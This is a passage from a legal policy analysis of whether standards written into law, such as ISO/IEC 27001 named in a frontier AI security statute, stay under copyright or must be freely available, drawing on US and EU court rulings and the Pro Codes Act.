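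Georgia lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, because "no one can own the law", officials who can make law are not the "authors", for copyright purposes, of what they write in that role. The commission was an arm of the legislature, and it counted as the author of the notes because LexisNexis wrote them for hire. Georgia therefore had no copyright in the notes, even though they had no legal force.

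The rule depends on who wrote a text, so it doesn't apply to the work of private bodies that have no power to make law. If a state legislature commissioned a standard for securing model weights and took the copyright, as Georgia did with its notes, anyone could copy the standard. If the legislature instead adopted a standard that ISO already owned, the Georgia ruling would not decide whether ISO kept its copyright.

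### Fair use for standards that agencies have adopted

Public.Resource.Org had also posted hundreds of private standards that federal agencies had incorporated into their rules. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. A trial judge first ruled for the standards bodies, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back for reconsideration in 2018. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that posting 184 of the standards was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

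Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. Mondaq's *Publishing Technical Standards Incorporated By Reference In The Law* describes how the D.C. Circuit applied them:

- **Purpose.** The publishers told engineers what current best practice was, while Public.Resource.Org told the public what the law was. It copied the text word for word, but for a different purpose and without profit.
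- **Nature of the work.** Technical standards are mostly factual, and copyright protects facts less than fiction.
- **Amount copied.** If an agency gives legal effect to a whole standard, people need the whole standard.
- **Effect on sales.** The evidence was unclear, and the court treated this factor as neutral.

The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. It also left in place the trial judge's ruling that it was not fair use to post standards that no government had incorporated into law.

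### A business that posts standards

UpCodes, a company that runs a searchable library of building codes, extended the argument to commercial websites. Philadelphia has adopted the International Building Code, which requires builders to follow certain ASTM standards. In 2024 UpCodes posted ten of them, on steel and aluminium, without a licence. Anyone with an account could read them for free, and paying customers also got search and note-taking tools. ASTM sued and asked the court to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continued.

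On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for UpCodes in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (reproduced on FindLaw). It adopted the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about the purpose of the use, noting that UpCodes posted only the editions that had become law, even when ASTM had replaced them. UpCodes charged for its tools but let people read the standards for free, so its profit motive did not outweigh that purpose. The court also saw no reason to treat ASTM's standards differently because Philadelphia had adopted them through another private document.

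UpCodes could also copy the parts of a standard that impose no duties. In one ASTM standard for steel pipe piles, the binding text forbids walls more than 12.5% thinner than the nominal thickness, and a table in a non-binding appendix lists the resulting minimums. The court thought a reader needed both. However, a code that only mentions a standard does not make all of the standard's text law, so how much a website may copy depends on how much of the standard the code adopts.

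The court was less sure whether free copies would hurt ASTM's sales. They could obviously replace paid ones, but ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, and sales of the old editions fell sharply after the updates. ASTM showed that some subscribers had looked at the copies on UpCodes, but not that any had cancelled. The court concluded that the harm appeared limited, but that "many important questions remain unanswered".

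The court found only that UpCodes will probably win. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) lists the ruling as preliminary, and ASTM could still produce better evidence of lost sales. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court accepted a lofty statement of purpose too easily. This criticism has some force, since both ASTM and UpCodes serve architects and builders who want to comply with building codes.

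Neither appeals court covers California, New York or Illinois. Older decisions in the circuits that cover California and New York favoured publishers. In 1994 the Second Circuit protected the copyright in a guide to used-car values that state insurance rules referred to. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit let the American Medical Association keep its copyright in medical procedure codes that a federal agency required on claims. Neither case involved a free public website, so a judge in San Francisco or New York could follow the newer rulings, but would not have to.

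The Third Circuit has since set a limit on permitted copying. On 29 September 2026 it ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries of court decisions to train a legal search tool. According to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the court noted that ROSS could have used the decisions themselves, which were free. UpCodes, by contrast, could not tell people what Philadelphia's law required without copying ASTM's text.

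### "Reasonably available" and read-only copies

Federal agencies must meet a separate test before they adopt an outside standard. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an incorporated document counts as published only if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected". Otherwise, the agency generally can't enforce it against someone who had no actual notice of its terms. In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register, which approves incorporations, declined to read the phrase as requiring free access, but it did require agencies to explain in their notices how they had made the material available.

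If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Under Secretary of Commerce named ISO/IEC 27001 in the federal minimum requirements, the test would apply. The Under Secretary could argue that the class affected consists of large AI developers, which can easily afford $149, while an opponent could argue that it also includes people whom a stolen model might harm. The first reading is easier to defend because the test protects people against rules that an agency might enforce against them.

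As a compromise, some standards bodies let people read adopted standards online for free. The D.C. Circuit was unimpressed by the versions it saw in 2023 because readers could not search, print or download the text. Those limits are a smaller nuisance in ISO/IEC 27001 than in a fire code of several hundred pages. If ISO offered a readable free copy, it could cite the ROSS ruling and argue that a website no longer needed to make its own copy.

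The Pro Codes Act would put this compromise into law. A standard would keep its copyright after a law adopted it by name, as long as people could read it for free on a public website. Senators John Cornyn, Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono and Thom Tillis introduced the Senate bill, S. 4145, on 19 March 2026. Earlier versions failed in several Congresses. The House version, H.R. 4072, covers federal, state and local laws, according to PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act*, so it could apply to a standard adopted in a state's frontier AI law.

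Standards bodies disagree about the bill. The National Fire Protection Association, whose president testified at a House hearing on 21 April, supports it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers opposes it, saying it would force private organisations to give their work away (ASME, 2026). The Association of Research Libraries also opposes the bill, but argues in *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes (Pro Codes)* (2026) that it would interfere with libraries' efforts to give the public access to the law.

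The bill might also settle less than its sponsors hope, because confirming copyright in adopted standards would not necessarily defeat a fair use defence. Fair use permits some copying of works that are under copyright, and both appeals courts ruled without holding that ASTM's copyright had ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) also raises the question of whether removing copyright from adopted standards instead would take private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

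The House bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026. Like the AI bills in Congress, both versions will lapse unless they pass by early January.

### Three rulings in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice approached the subject through the legal effect of standards rather than copyright. Its first important case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after floors in a Dublin youth centre cracked because the stone under them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and an Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, although a private body had written it.

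The Court said that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, and products that met it benefited from a presumption of conformity. According to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, many people had until then treated such standards as self-regulation outside the courts' reach.

*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned an EU law that limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide cigarettes may give off, and requires manufacturers to measure them using ISO standards named in the law. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the ISO test understates what smokers inhale, because it leaves open tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers and lips. The foundation asked the Dutch authorities to enforce the limits using a more realistic test.

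*Is it really all about the money*, a journal article, explains that the Court upheld the cigarette law but held that ISO standards bind the public generally only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. The EU had not published these standards. Companies, however, could obtain the official text through national standards bodies, and the standards bound those that had this access. The foundation could therefore ask the Dutch court to consider another method, but manufacturers could not avoid the ISO method because it was unpublished.

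The third case was about free access itself. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish organisation, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they are part of EU law, according to a copy of the Court's press release on IEU Monitoring (2024).

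The Court based this on the EU's rules about public access to documents and did not decide whether the standards were under copyright. Those rules leave copyright law in place, so receiving a standard from the Commission lets someone read it but does not give them the right to post it online.

### ISO and IEC against the Commission

On 27 September 2024 the Commission granted requests for access to standards that belong to ISO and IEC. The two bodies asked the General Court on 6 December to annul that decision. As the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) summarises their case, they make three complaints:

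- The Commission did not consult them before releasing their documents.
- It did not assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as distinct from harmonised ones.
- It did not assess whether disclosure would harm international relations.

The second complaint matters most to a lawmaker who wants to name ISO/IEC 27001. The 2024 judgment relied on the Commission's role in producing harmonised standards, from requesting them to citing them in the Official Journal. ISO writes most of its standards without a request from the Commission, but European bodies often adopt an ISO text as their own, so a harmonised standard may contain ISO's words. If ISO and IEC win on this ground, the public might have free access to a standard drafted in Europe but not to an equivalent one drafted in Geneva.

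The General Court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, warns that the dispute could cause European standards to diverge from international ones, because European bodies may no longer be able to adopt texts that ISO sells. That would affect the AI Act, since some of the standards that CEN and CENELEC planned to use to support it come from ISO and IEC.

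### An American frontier AI law that names ISO/IEC 27001

If a US state required large developers to conform to ISO/IEC 27001, nobody would gain a right to demand a free copy from ISO. Illinois requires copies to be readily available when an agency adopts an outside standard by rule, but ISO could argue that a document anyone can buy meets that condition. A state with such a requirement could enforce it against a developer, which could hardly claim that it had no way to learn what was in the standard.

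A website could publish the standard's text if the local courts followed the rulings on ASTM. Its legal case would depend on how the statute used the standard.

| How the statute uses ISO/IEC 27001 | Argument that the text is law | Likely effect on ISO's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to conform to the 2022 edition | Strong | Large until ISO replaces the edition, then smaller |
| Duty to conform to the current edition | Strong | Large, and repeated with each new edition |
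| Defence for developers that conform | Weaker, since nobody has to follow it, though it could decide a lawsuit | Large if a court allows copying |
| Duty to disclose which standards a developer uses | Very weak | Small |

The Third Circuit found limited harm mainly because the law lagged behind the publisher. Philadelphia's code still required old editions, and ASTM went on selling the new ones to people who wanted current practice. Dynamic incorporation, in which a law adopts whichever edition is current, would close that gap, and anyone could then post the edition that ISO most wants to sell. Because this would hurt the publisher more than static incorporation does, a court weighing lost sales might be more willing to rule in ISO's favour.

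Naming ISO/IEC 27001 could also bring other paid documents into the law. A website operator could argue that readers need ISO/IEC 27000 for its definitions, much as builders in Philadelphia need the ASTM standards behind the building code. The argument would be weaker for ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on the controls, because ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require companies to follow that guidance.

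The existing frontier AI laws fall in the last row of the table. A developer's promise to follow ISO/IEC 27001 in its framework does not mean the state has adopted the standard, so a website that posted the standard would have trouble arguing that it published "only what the law is". A journalist or researcher who wants to know what the developer promised therefore has to buy the standard, even though the state could enforce the promise.

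If a model's weights were stolen, an injured person could probably cite a paid standard in a negligence case. Apart from such cases, the public would rely on the state to act, and would mostly use the standard to judge whether to complain.

### A European law that names it

The EU rulings would produce a different result if lawmakers amended Article 55 of the AI Act to require ISO/IEC 27001. Under the tobacco ruling, the standard would bind developers because they can buy the official text, but it would not bind the public unless the EU published it in the Official Journal. An organisation that thought the standard too weak could therefore ask a court to consider other evidence of adequate security, and the Commission could not simply reply that the developer had a certificate.

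Any EU resident could ask the Commission for any copy of the standard it held, but the outcome would depend on the case ISO and IEC have brought. If the Commission instead cited a European version of the standard as a harmonised standard under the Act, the request would have a much stronger basis under the toy safety judgment. A resident who received the copy would still need permission to republish it.

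### When only a few companies are bound

Building codes bind homeowners and small contractors, but the state frontier AI laws put their main duties on a few very large companies, which can easily afford a standard and employ people to read it. If free access served only to let those who must obey a law find out what it requires, there would be little objection to charging for the standards written into these laws.

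The Third Circuit named others who benefit from free access, including the residents a building code protects, officials who enforce it, reporters, and people who want to change the law. An AI law has similar readers. Auditors in Illinois would need the standard to test a developer's claims, although an audit firm would buy it as a business expense. An employee who suspected the developer of breaking its promises might hesitate to ask the compliance department for a copy. Researchers could buy a copy, but to compare several developers they might also need to publish long extracts, which ISO could challenge.

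Foreign regulators can usually get ISO standards through their national standards bodies. A shared international document may be easier for them to use than an American one, but the EU's AI Office would still find SP 800-53 simpler to quote to a developer or include in guidance, because it is free and NIST places few limits on copying.

These readers would learn little about any particular developer from free access to ISO/IEC 27001, since the details that matter are in the company's own scope and Statement of Applicability. Copyright would be a larger obstacle if a law named a private standard with detailed requirements, such as a maximum rate for outgoing data or the number of people who must approve a transfer, because readers would need the text to check a developer's published claims against it.

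A legislature that preferred ISO/IEC 27001 could pay ISO and IEC for the right to publish it with the statute. Even if the law bound only a dozen developers, ISO would probably base the fee on the sales it expected to lose in every other industry, where companies could then read the standard for free.
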